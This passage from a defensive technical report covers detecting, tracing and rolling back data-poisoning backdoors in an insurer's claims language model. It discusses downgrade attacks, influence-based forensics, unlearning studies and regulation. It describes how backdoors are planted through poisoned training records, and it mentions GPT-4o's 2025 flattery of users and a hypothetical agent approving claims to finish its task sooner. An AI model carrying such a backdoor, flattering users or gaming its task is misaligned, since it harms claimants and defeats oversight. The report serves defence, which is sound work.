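To remove one record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the checkpoint saved before the record's slice was added. With ten shards of equal size, this takes at most a tenth of the work of full retraining. Slicing helps less, speeding up retraining by at most 1.5 times on average for one record in a random position.

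Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who ask a company to delete their data, and such requests are rare. Poison often comes in larger quantities. For N records in S shards, removing K records at random together requires retraining on an expected

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

records. The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a particular shard contains none of the K records. With ten shards and 250 poisoned records, it is

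0.9^250 ≈ 0.000000000004

The chance that any of the ten shards contains no poisoned records is less than one in 20 billion. The insurer would have to retrain all ten, on 1,999,750 records, and would have gained nothing by splitting the model. In the experiments, SISA stopped saving time once the number of deletions passed about three times the number of shards, or about 30 deletions here.

The insurer would do much better to divide the data by supplier, with four suppliers in each shard. All 250 poisoned records then fall into one shard.

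| How the insurer divides the data | Shards with poison | Cost of replaying seven weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10 of 10 | 280 GPU-hours |
| By supplier | 1 of 10 | 28 GPU-hours |

Dividing by supplier also lets the insurer switch off the poisoned model immediately and use the other nine while retraining it. Even before the poisoning is discovered, the nine clean models would often outvote the one with a backdoor.

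Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea, grouping the people most likely to request deletion into a few small shards. This reduced retraining, but accuracy on a set of house-number images fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Dividing the data by supplier could reduce the insurer's accuracy by more than that. If one supplier sends only motor claims and another only storm damage, each model will be trained on only one type of claim.

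SISA lowers accuracy even with random shards, because each model learns from less data. On simple image tasks, the loss exceeded five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories, the correct answer was among the system's top five guesses 16 percentage points less often, though averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes reduced the loss to about 12. The losses were much smaller when training started from a pre-trained model. With ten shards, the first guess was right about four percentage points less often, and the top-five loss was under one point. This is the closest comparison for the insurer, which also starts from a pre-trained model, but all of these tests used image classifiers.

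SISA is harder to use with a language model because ten models can't easily vote on the wording of a claim summary, as they could on whether a picture shows a cat. The insurer could average their predictions for each token, but it would then have to run ten models of 8 billion parameters for every answer and keep old checkpoints for each. Some newer systems avoid this. For example, S3T, which Abdullah X describes, confines data to small add-on components instead of whole models. Without such a system, SISA probably costs the insurer more every week than a 280 GPU-hour replay would in a rare emergency.

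### What has to return with the weights

Restoring only the week 9 weights could produce a service that nobody has tested, in which the old weights run with parts designed for week 16.

| Component | What goes wrong if it doesn't match |
| --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | The model receives token numbers that mean something else to it, or that it has never seen |
| System prompt and chat template | The instructions may rely on behaviour the model learned after week 9 |
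| Retrieval index | Searches return irrelevant documents if the index and the search model come from different versions |
| Safety filters | Filters tuned to the week 16 release's answers may miss bad answers from the week 9 release, or block good ones |
| Serving settings | A different compression method or length limit can change the answers |

The simplest protection is to save all of these as one signed bundle with every release. If the insurer waits until an emergency to assemble the bundle, somebody will probably have overwritten the tokenizer by then.

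The retrieval index stores each document as a list of numbers calculated by an embedding model, and a search works only if the same model processes the question. An exact copy of the week 9 index would work, but it would lack seven weeks of new policy terms. Rebuilding the index from current documents with the week 9 embedding model is usually better, after checking the documents as carefully as the training data.

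Attackers can poison the index a model searches without changing the model's weights, and restoring old weights would not remove the false passages. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes an experiment on a small computer that answers questions from a stored library. The researchers picked 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and released the 150 passages as a validly signed update.

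A rollback also undoes improvements. Suppose the insurer patched a security flaw in the software that runs the model in week 11, and trained the model not to reveal other customers' details in week 14. It can keep the patch by running the week 9 weights on current software, provided it has tested that combination. But the rollback removes the week 14 improvement, which exists only in the weights of later releases. Until the replay is finished, the insurer needs a substitute, such as a filter that blocks answers containing another customer's name.

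To avoid discovering these losses afterwards, the insurer should keep a list of every security fix, with the release that introduced it and whether it is in the software or the weights. When choosing a rollback target, the insurer then reads the list from that release onwards and decides how to replace each fix that would disappear.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the week 9 release changes only future answers. Poisoned releases had been handling claims for six weeks at the time of discovery. If the insurer processes 5,000 claims a week, about 30,000 decisions may need review, and some of the payments will be hard to recover.

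Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a hypothetical case in which foreign agents put a backdoor into a coding assistant, and its developer discovers it nine months later. By then the assistant has written flawed software for banks, the military and much of the economy. Restoring a clean assistant would be easy compared with checking nine months of code, and in the scenario people end up rewriting the affected systems from scratch.

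Other models can also be poisoned. If another team at the insurer distilled the week 12 release by training a smaller model to imitate its answers, the smaller model may have learned the backdoor. Rolling back the main model doesn't change the smaller one, which has its own weights and releases. It also doesn't remove synthetic data that the poisoned releases generated, which may be in datasets other teams still use. Because of subliminal learning, reading that data may not reveal the problem.

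The insurer should therefore block the hashes of all seven poisoned releases as soon as it identifies them, and stop other teams from training on the releases' output. This takes minutes if the insurer has recorded which model generated each piece of synthetic data. If it hasn't, it may have to set aside all synthetic data from those weeks.

### Attackers who force a return to an old version

A release's signature stays valid after the insurer discovers that the release is poisoned, so the week 12 release still passes a signature check in week 17. Anyone who can get the insurer's servers to load it can bring back the backdoor without forging anything. This is a downgrade attack, in which the attacker makes a system install an old, genuine version with a known weakness.

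Ordinary software has had this problem for years. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a program based on The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates securely. Because go-tuf didn't check properly for downgrades, attackers could make computers install older software with known vulnerabilities. Preventing such downgrades is one of the framework's main purposes, so the mistake shows how easy the check is to get wrong.

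*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* combines several defences. Each update has a number and an expiry date. The device accepts only numbers higher than the last one it installed, and it rejects signatures from keys that the publisher has revoked. The first version of the code contained a mistake here too. It checked the signature against every trusted key but checked only the key named in the update for revocation. An attacker with a revoked key could sign an update, name the current key and have it accepted. The researchers found the flaw during a review, corrected it and repeated their tests.

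Saved training states need similar protection, since someone could swap in an old one before training resumes. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a system that trains models inside a protected area of a processor. The system saves each model with a hash chain of all the inputs so far, and stores the latest hash separately. If someone restores an older save, its hash won't match the stored one.

The insurer should also expect the freeze attack listed by The Update Framework, in which an attacker keeps sending a computer the same old files so that it doesn't detect new ones. A server at the insurer might keep using the week 16 release because it never received the order to stop. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. If each approval lasts two weeks, a server that receives no new approval stops using the release when the old one expires.

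In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the recorded version number far above its real value. Genuine updates then look like downgrades, and the system rejects them. The insurer can reduce this risk by configuring servers to accept only the next few version numbers and requiring two approvals for any larger jump.

Rules against downgrades would also block the insurer's own rollback to week 9. The insurer should therefore republish the week 9 bundle as a new release, with a higher number, a new signature and a new expiry date. The servers will install it as an ordinary update. Two people should approve the new release, because an attacker inside the company could invent an emergency to bring back a vulnerable version. One person can still withdraw the week 16 release at once and send claims to human staff while the approvers decide.

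### How quickly OpenAI withdrew a model

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 gives some idea of how long a rollback takes, although the cause was not poisoning. The update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI blamed its own changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

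| Date in April 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | The company concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | It starts returning to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback finishes, after about 24 hours |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI restored the old version for free users first, and for paying users later on the Tuesday. OpenAI says it spent a day on the change to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

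This was close to the easiest possible rollback. The fault was visible in ordinary conversations, OpenAI noticed it within days, and it could restore the previous version without searching for a clean release or repeating any training. The switch still took a day. The insurer has far fewer servers and could probably switch faster, but it would first have to work out that it needed to restore the seventh release back.

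The quick change to the system prompt would also be less useful against a backdoor. OpenAI could write instructions against flattery because it could see the flattery, but an insurer that doesn't know the backdoor's trigger has little to put in the prompt and should take the model out of service instead.

### A timed restoration drill

A saved release may be unusable because the storage has failed, the only person who knows the password has left, or the old software does not run on current graphics processors. The insurer can check by restoring a saved release under time pressure, on separate servers that no customer uses.

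Before the drill, its leader picks an old delivery at random and writes down which releases depend on it. Timing starts when the leader tells the staff that this delivery is poisoned.

| Task | Deadline | The insurer passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw the current model | 15 minutes | No test server gives its answers, and new claims go to human staff |
| Find the last clean release | 1 hour | The staff name the release the leader wrote down, and every later one |
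| Retrieve the full bundle | 2 hours | Every hash matches the append-only log, and the signature is valid |
| Test the bundle | 4 hours | At least 495 of 500 saved prompts get the same answers as before, and every lost security fix has a substitute |
| Put it into service | 6 hours | Every server reports the right hash and refuses a validly signed poisoned release |
| Replay one weekly run | 24 hours | The new model passes the release tests, and the log shows that training never used the bad delivery |

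The first deadline is the most important because stopping the model stops the harm. The insurer can meet it only if staff can process claims without the model, so they should spend an hour of the drill doing that.

The insurer saved the 500 prompts and their answers when it first published the release. The table allows five mismatches because rounding on different processors may change a few answers. More than five suggests that part of the bundle is missing or wrong. A perfect match doesn't show that the release is clean, because a poisoned release would also reproduce its old answers. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing backups for poisoning as well.

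The drill leader should choose the release to restore from the whole retention period. Last week's release will nearly always load, because the staff were using it a few days ago, while a release from 20 weeks ago may depend on software that nobody has installed since. In some drills, the leader should also declare the main storage unavailable or tell the most experienced engineer not to help.

Replaying one week takes 40 GPU-hours, or five hours on eight GPUs, so it fits easily into the drill. Seven times the measured time is a better estimate for the insurer's case than the planned 35 hours, because the measured time includes finding data and restarting failed jobs. Once a year, the insurer should replay several weeks in a row to test whether staff can continue training from a state they have just rebuilt. A one-week replay doesn't test this because it starts from a state saved during the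 original training.

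## Tracing the poison and repairing the model

The leader of a drill tells the staff which delivery is poisoned, but in a real incident the insurer may start with only a single claim that its model approved for no good reason. It then has to find out whether poisoned data caused the approval, which records were poisoned, and which other models were trained on them.

### The first hours

If the model may be approving fraudulent claims, engineers should take it out of service at once and have human staff take over. They should not patch or overwrite the model, so that it can still be examined. They should also suspend automatic deletion and cancel the next weekly training run, which would carry any backdoor into week 17.

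Someone outside the model team should then copy the evidence to write-once storage and log its hashes, since an employee may have planted the poison. The evidence includes:

- the full week 16 bundle, with its templates, filters and retrieval index
- the suspicious requests and answers, with the documents the model retrieved and the settings it used
- the data, logs and saved training states for every release still in storage
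- approvals, access logs and the session transcripts of any AI agents

If a supplier may have been compromised, the insurer should phone, because the attacker could be reading the supplier's email.

Next, staff check whether the weights are at fault. They repeat the suspicious request on the preserved copy, first without the retrieval index and then with an older system prompt. If the bad answer persists, they run the request about 20 times on each saved version, from the base model to week 16. In the insurer's case, the answers would be normal up to week 9 and often wrong from week 10, which suggests a problem in week 10's data, code or weights.

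This test can date the poisoning too late. If an attacker had added a few records each week starting in week 7, the backdoor might not have worked until week 10. The week 9 release would then behave normally despite containing some of the poison, so investigators should also check the deliveries from the weeks just before the change.

Investigators trace back from the bad answer to the records that caused it, and forward from those records to everything they reached. Tracing forward mostly means searching the lineage records. Investigators start with the delivery that contained the poisoned records, then find the dataset versions that included it, the models trained on those versions, and any data or smaller models made from those models' answers. They repeat the search until it finds nothing new. The search should include near-copies of the poisoned records, because a second supplier may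 have sent the same text.

### Testing one supplier at a time

The easiest way to trace a bad answer back to the poisoned records is to search the training data for unusual words in the request and answer. If the model approves every claim that mentions a certain garage, the garage's name is probably in the poisoned records. The search fails if the trigger is a subject or a writing style, or if nobody can tell which part of the request matters.

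Investigators can also test the data by origin. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) divided training data into segments by source, such as the device or account that sent it. They trained one model with each segment and one without it, then compared the two on data they trusted. If the model trained without the segment did better, they removed that segment. Testing whole segments makes the harm easier to see than testing single records, and takes far fewer training runs.

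They also adapted the method for cases where no data is trustworthy. They put half of each segment in the training set and half in the evaluation set, then removed the segment being tested from both. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training set lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation data marked correct answers as mistakes. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, which exposed the bad source.

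Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, and they tested simple classifiers on data from simulated devices. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the insurer would have to compare models on the suspicious requests instead. The method would also take 1,560 GPU-hours, because the insurer would have to retrain the model 40 times, leaving out a different supplier each time, and each run takes 39 GPU-hours. If two suppliers had each sent enough poison to plant the backdoor, it would remain when either one was left out.

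A design that uses less compute starts from the week 9 release and trains 40 separate copies, each on one supplier's week 10 delivery. Each run takes about one GPU-hour, so all 40 together use as much compute as a normal weekly run. A copy trained on poisoned data should still learn the backdoor, because the number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share of the data, but the runs should use small batches to spread those records over many training steps. The design would miss poison that an attacker had split among several suppliers, and nobody appears to have tested it on a model like the insurer's.

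### Poison forensics and influence scores

If the insurer has no useful record of where its data came from, it has to trace the poison through the model. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one wrong answer and eliminates the training records that did not cause it. The method groups records by their effect on the model's weights, then uses a quick form of unlearning to cancel one group's effect. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the method rules out that group and divides the remaining records, repeating the process until only the records responsible are left.

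In tests on image and malware classifiers, the method found more than 96.8% of the poisoned records (its recall), and more than 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned (its precision). At those rates, the insurer would find 242 of its 250 poisoned records and wrongly flag about four others. The method also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it. But it needs the full training data, and these results don't show that it works on a language model.

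Tracing is harder in federated learning, where contributors train on their own machines and share only changes to the model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first forensic method for that setting.

Influence functions estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer:

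influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(record)

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer or the record, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A high score means training on the record made the answer more likely.

In practice, plain influence scores find few of the poisoned records and flag many clean ones. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets better results by measuring how the scores change. The method takes one image that the model gets wrong because of the poison, gives it a random label, and blurs, rotates or recolours it. Each change breaks the link between the image and the poison, so the poisoned records' scores drop, while clean records' scores show no clear trend. It flags records whose scores fall sharply under nearly all the changes.

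The team tested this on image classifiers with 125 to 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Across three kinds of attack, removing the images this method flagged and repairing the model worked better than doing the same with any of the five other detection methods they tried. When the method flagged clean images by mistake, this did little harm if the model was repaired by retraining, but the model lost a lot of accuracy if the repair edited its weights directly.

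Influence methods need the weights, all the training data and at least one answer that the poison definitely caused. They are also hard to scale. One gradient for the insurer's model has 8 billion numbers and takes 16 GB, so storing one for each of the 2,000,000 records would take 32 petabytes. H would have 8 billion rows and columns, so researchers approximate it. The insurer should first narrow the search to one delivery, then calculate the scores on the week 10 release, because six more rounds of training changed the weights after that.

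Recent work on language models can help with tracing, though none of it is a complete method. The score that Keenan and colleagues use to recognise triggered inputs might also rank training records against a bad answer. Investigators with a large set of known poisoned records could use Kaneko's approach to reconstruct the trigger rule and search for more. Having another model read the training data, as Lamerton and Roger did, would be much easier once the insurer had narrowed its search to 50,000 records.

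### Why deleting the known poison may not help

Suppose the insurer finds some of the poisoned records, deletes them and trains again. If the undiscovered ones are enough to plant the backdoor, the new model will have it too. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied this problem, which they call corrective unlearning. It means repairing a model when the developer has identified only a fraction α of the bad data:

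α = identified bad records / all bad records

Researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in a standard training set by adding a small white patch to each and giving them all the same label. The model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. The researchers then deleted between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement until they had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images, leaving no more than about 100 in the training set.

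Retraining is the gold standard when someone asks a company to delete their data, because the company knows exactly which records to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is no longer the gold standard when some of the poisoned records are unknown.

The harm done by bad records that a cleanup misses depends on what those records have in common. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, point out that a few examples can teach a model a shared pattern, such as "this patch means that label". Random labelling mistakes have no shared pattern, so any that remain mostly affect the model's answers to those same examples. A backdoor relies on a shared pattern, so it is among the worst faults to clean up only partially.

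The insurer can estimate α by running two independent searches. If one finds a poisoned records, the other finds b, and m records appear in both, the total is roughly

a × b / m

Suppose a text search finds 150 poisoned records, reviewers find 100, and 60 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 250. Together, the two searches have found 190 different records, or 76% of that total, which leaves about 60 undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious records. Nobody knows whether the 60 undiscovered records would be enough to plant the backdoor again.

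If the insurer knows the source, it can avoid this uncertainty by deleting the whole delivery. This would remove 49,750 good records along with the 250 bad ones, but the whole delivery is only about 2.5% of the week's data.

### Repairing a model from part of the poison

Some unlearning methods can do better than retraining when much of the poison hasn't been identified, because they edit the weights instead of training again on data that is still contaminated. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) measures how important each weight is to the known poison and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important to the poison. A backdoor trigger can depend on only a few weights, so a small sample of the poison may be enough to locate them.

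In experiments by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the patch backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned data had been identified. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on the other. It failed completely when they had swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, probably because the resulting error involved many weights.

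Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved on SSD in *Potion* by making the importance measure less sensitive to extreme values and choosing more carefully when to stop. Their program shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's label to far fewer of the known poisoned images. They use this drop as a sign that the model has forgotten the trigger, including on poisoned images they haven't identified.

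They report the share of poison "healed", which is the repaired model's accuracy on images with the trigger as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

| Repair | Poison healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.24% | None |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | None |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

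These are averages over two image datasets with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images each, and with 10% to 100% of the poison identified. The retraining figure therefore combines poor results when much of the poison was unidentified with good results when little was. Doing nothing scored 18.24%, so the scale doesn't start at zero. With only one poisoned image identified, Potion still healed 68%, though results varied widely.

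Potion did less well in some harder tests. It healed 81% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and 71% for the patch attack on a dataset with 1,000 categories. Retraining scored 26% and 40% in the same tests. The experiments did not include label swaps, and the later work on REM found that Potion fails on faults without a shared pattern. None of these studies tested Potion on a language model, and a backdoor that makes a model write harmful text may involve many more weights than a white patch does.

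### When all the poison is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that none matched retraining across the different attacks, even with a complete list of the poisoned records. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The tests covered an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

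Continuing to train on clean data worked fairly well against an attack on general accuracy. It raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks on particular inputs. None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed a backdoor triggered by a chosen word.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to undo. It appears to move the weights further than ordinary records do, so undoing it takes more training. It may also move them in a direction that clean data hardly affects, in which case more clean training wouldn't help much. Their evidence for both comes from simple linear models, so the explanation is tentative for large models.

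They also found that a common test of unlearning can be misleading. The test uses the model's loss to infer whether a record was in its training data. Most of the methods did well on it, although a more sensitive test showed that the poison still influenced the model. The insurer should therefore test a repaired model directly for the bad behaviour.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers, again assuming that the developer has identified all the poisoned data. How well a method removed the poison depended heavily on the type of attack. In all three evaluations, no approximate method was reliable across attacks. Their retraining results differ because Goel and colleagues left some of the poison in the data, while the other two teams removed it all. SSD's success against the patch backdoor is consistent with its failures elsewhere, since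 the attacks were different.

Gradient ascent reverses training on the unwanted records, making the model worse at predicting them. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found that it usually either changed an image classifier very little or badly damaged it. They also proved that a version of the method that trains on the remaining data as well can leave a simple model further from a properly retrained one than it was before. This happens because the records to forget resemble those to keep, and the insurer's poisoned claims probably look much like its real ones.

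*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can remain distinguishable from retrained ones on slightly altered inputs, even when none of the training data was poisoned. A repaired model might therefore ignore the known trigger but respond to a slight variation of it.

Evidence on repairing language models from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Rezaei and colleagues (2025), cited in the REM paper, found that methods for erasing knowledge may fail to restore what a model knew before the corruption. An insurer needs the model to handle the affected claims correctly again, as well as to stop giving the attacker's answer. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Pythia runs but failed to remove the one that Hu and colleagues planted. The *BackFlush* results are more encouraging, though they come from backdoors with known triggers.

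### Choosing a repair

The choice depends on how much of the poison the insurer can remove and how much harm the behaviour could do. An effect is mild if staff can recognise it and a filter can block it, as with an advertisement at the end of a claim summary. It is severe if the model could make wrong payments or leak data, or if nobody knows what the backdoor does.

| What the insurer knows | Mild effect | Severe effect |
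| --- | --- | --- |
| The source, so it can remove all the suspect data | Filter the answers, then replay without that data | Withdraw the model, restore a clean release, then replay without that data |
| When the poison entered, but not its source | Filter or try unlearning while tracing continues | Withdraw, restore an earlier release, and replay using only data from outside the suspect period |
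| Some of the poison, but neither source nor date | Try unlearning, and keep tracing | Withdraw, then retrain fully on data that staff have checked again |
| Only the bad behaviour | Filter the answers, and keep tracing | Withdraw until tracing gives a safe starting point |

Unlearning is listed only for mild effects because the insurer can't yet rely on it for a language model. It is a temporary measure, and staff need to know the trigger well enough to test whether the unlearning worked. A company that can't afford to retrain might accept unlearning for longer, but it should keep the filter in place.

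Full retraining is wasted if the poison is still in the data, and replay is better whenever a clean release exists.

Suppose that just after the week 16 release, a supplier reports that an intruder altered its week 10 delivery. The insurer withdraws the model and restores the week 9 release. The lineage records show which seven releases learned from the delivery. The intruder may have stayed longer than the supplier thinks, so the insurer replays the seven weeks of training without that delivery or the supplier's next six. This removes 350,000 of the 14,000,000 records from those weeks, and the replay takes just under 280 GPU-hours. If the intrusion might have begun two weeks earlier, starting from the week 7 release would add two runs, or about 80 GPU-hours.

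Before releasing the new model, staff test it with prompts from the 250 poisoned records and variations of those prompts. They run the same prompts on the week 9 release to see what normal answers look like.

Suppose instead that nobody phones, and a claims handler notices that the model approves every claim involving one garage. The insurer withdraws the model, and tests on its saved versions show the behaviour began in week 10. It puts the week 9 release back into service while investigators search for the garage's name. If the search doesn't identify a supplier, they do the 40 short training runs, one for each delivery. If one of them reproduces the behaviour, the insurer can remove that supplier's data and continue as in the first case.

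If none does, the investigators repeat the whole week 10 run from its log. If the repeated run produces the backdoor, the poison may be split among several suppliers. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the data, code or weights without recording it, and the investigators should examine employees and their accounts.

The insurer can start the repair before it has an answer. It can leave out week 10 entirely, check the code, and replay weeks 11 to 16 from the week 9 release, which would take 240 GPU-hours, testing the model on the garage claims after every run. If the behaviour returned after the week 13 run, the insurer would go back to the week 12 result and leave out week 13 as well. If the tests had shown the behaviour in the base model, none of the insurer's releases would be safe, and staff would have to process claims by hand until the insurer had retrained the model on a different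 base.

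## Judging whether the controls are in place

The insurer could have written procedures for all of these controls without following them. Supervisors, auditors and large customers may therefore want to check for themselves. The rules that bind the insurer determine what evidence they can demand and what they can only request.

### What binds an insurer in Europe

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning. It doesn't specify how much lineage or testing is enough.

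The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies, so a model that handles motor claims would probably fall outside Article 15(5) even after 2027. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems' compliance.

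The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires them to record, test and approve changes to their IT systems, to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically, and to test their recovery plans at least once a year. DORA doesn't mention poisoning, but a supervisor could reasonably use it to ask an insurer for a timed restore of the claims model.

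EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, sets the clearest expectation on lineage in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which covers insurers' AI systems outside the high-risk class. It expects insurers to keep records of training data, test data and modelling methods so that results can be reproduced and traced. The opinion creates no new law, but the national supervisors it is addressed to can use it when they judge an insurer.

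Three technical standards add detail, and none of them is compulsory in itself:

- ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. It asks developers to document where public training data came from and when they collected it, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their datasets. It also covers hashes for released model components and the ability to restore a known good state.
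- ISO/IEC 27090, which reached the draft ballot stage in 2025, offers guidance on threats to AI systems, including poisoning. It sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it.
- prEN 18282 is the draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI. It matters most for Article 15(5), because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed for the purpose. A draft doesn't have that effect.

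A customer can still make any of these binding by writing it into a contract.

### NIST's advice on recovery

The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues is voluntary US guidance. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security goals, and gives separate advice for three purposes: securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The insurer's claims model belongs under the first purpose, but most of the specific advice on recovering from poisoning is under the second.

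| Outcome | Advice for securing AI systems | Advice for AI used in cyber defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding when to start recovery | Standard practice applies | Define what triggers the rollback of an AI component |
| Removing the cause of an incident | Standard practice applies | Deal with root causes, including poisoned training data |
| Confirming that a restored system is sound | Standard practice applies | Check restored models and data for residual poisoning |
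| Checking backups before using them | Data that caused the incident may need changing | Test model and dataset backups for poisoning or drift |
| Keeping backups | Keep tested backups of validated models, clean datasets and settings | The same |

In the draft, "standard cybersecurity practices apply" means that NIST identified no considerations unique to AI and that an existing security programme is sufficient. That position is hard to defend for a poisoned model. A standard backup check confirms that the files are complete and unaltered, and the insurer's week 12 release would pass both tests. A model used for cyber defence is also no more likely than a claims model to have poisoned backups.

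The advice for securing AI systems covers some of these controls. It gives the highest priority to tracking where data came from, and notes that modified data could be a sign of poisoning. It also calls for a record of which dataset version trained each model, and for incident plans that include restoring earlier models and possibly earlier datasets. The insurer should apply both columns, because an assessor who read only that one could pass an insurer that had no rollback trigger and never checked a restored model for poisoning.

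NIST may still change this. It planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, and its April slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) list the meaning of "standard practices" as a topic for discussion. The December 2025 text appears to be the latest draft. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI".

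The same order renamed a more detailed NIST project, a set of overlays that adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays became COSIS on 20 October 2026, and NIST left its earlier documents unaltered. The overlays could become more useful to an assessor than the Profile, because NIST already publishes procedures for assessing the controls in the catalogue. But the first overlay, which NIST released as an annotated outline in January 2026, covers models that make predictions. The insurer's model writes text, so it needs the planned overlays on generative AI and on developers. In April, NIST expected to produce the series during 2026 and early 2027.

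### Why a backdoor is not a "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their definition of a control incident does not cover a model with a backdoor. According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules, security measures or oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

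Suppose the insurer's model approves a false claim because the claim mentions a certain garage. The attacker gave that instruction in advance, through the 250 training records, so the agencies would treat the approval as instructed. If an agent with no backdoor approved the same claim because it had found that approving claims finished its task sooner, nobody would have instructed it, and the event could be a control incident. The agencies want to distinguish systems that depart from their task on their own from those that somebody has attacked.

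A poisoned model belongs under ordinary cybersecurity incident response. The working definition of a cybersecurity incident in Nelson's NIST slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), includes cases in which AI is the victim or target. NIST's general incident-handling guide, SP 800-61, does not yet include the AI-specific advice NIST intends to add. According to MeriTalk, NIST promises in its road map to update the guide and issue related guidance on incidents involving training data and models, but sets no deadlines. In the meantime, a company can start from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), an industry document with a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data.

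In the first hours of an investigation, staff can't yet tell whether somebody planted the behaviour or it emerged by accident. The insurer shouldn't wait to find out, because several of the October practices suit both cases. They include preserving weights and intermediate checkpoints, rebuilding from verified copies, and replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it.

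The US arrangement with the nearest deadlines is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by only six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover lineage and rollback, they could be important for companies that build on the six developers' models.

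Law firms writing in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* and in the National Law Review expect regulators, courts or business partners to use the voluntary NIST documents as a benchmark for reasonable care. Law firms have an interest in saying so, but the prediction is plausible because a court deciding what a careful company would have done will look for written guidance.

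### Four tests for an assessor

An assessor can learn more by starting with four tests whose results are hard for staff to prepare in advance than by starting with documents, because the people who wrote the documents chose what to include.

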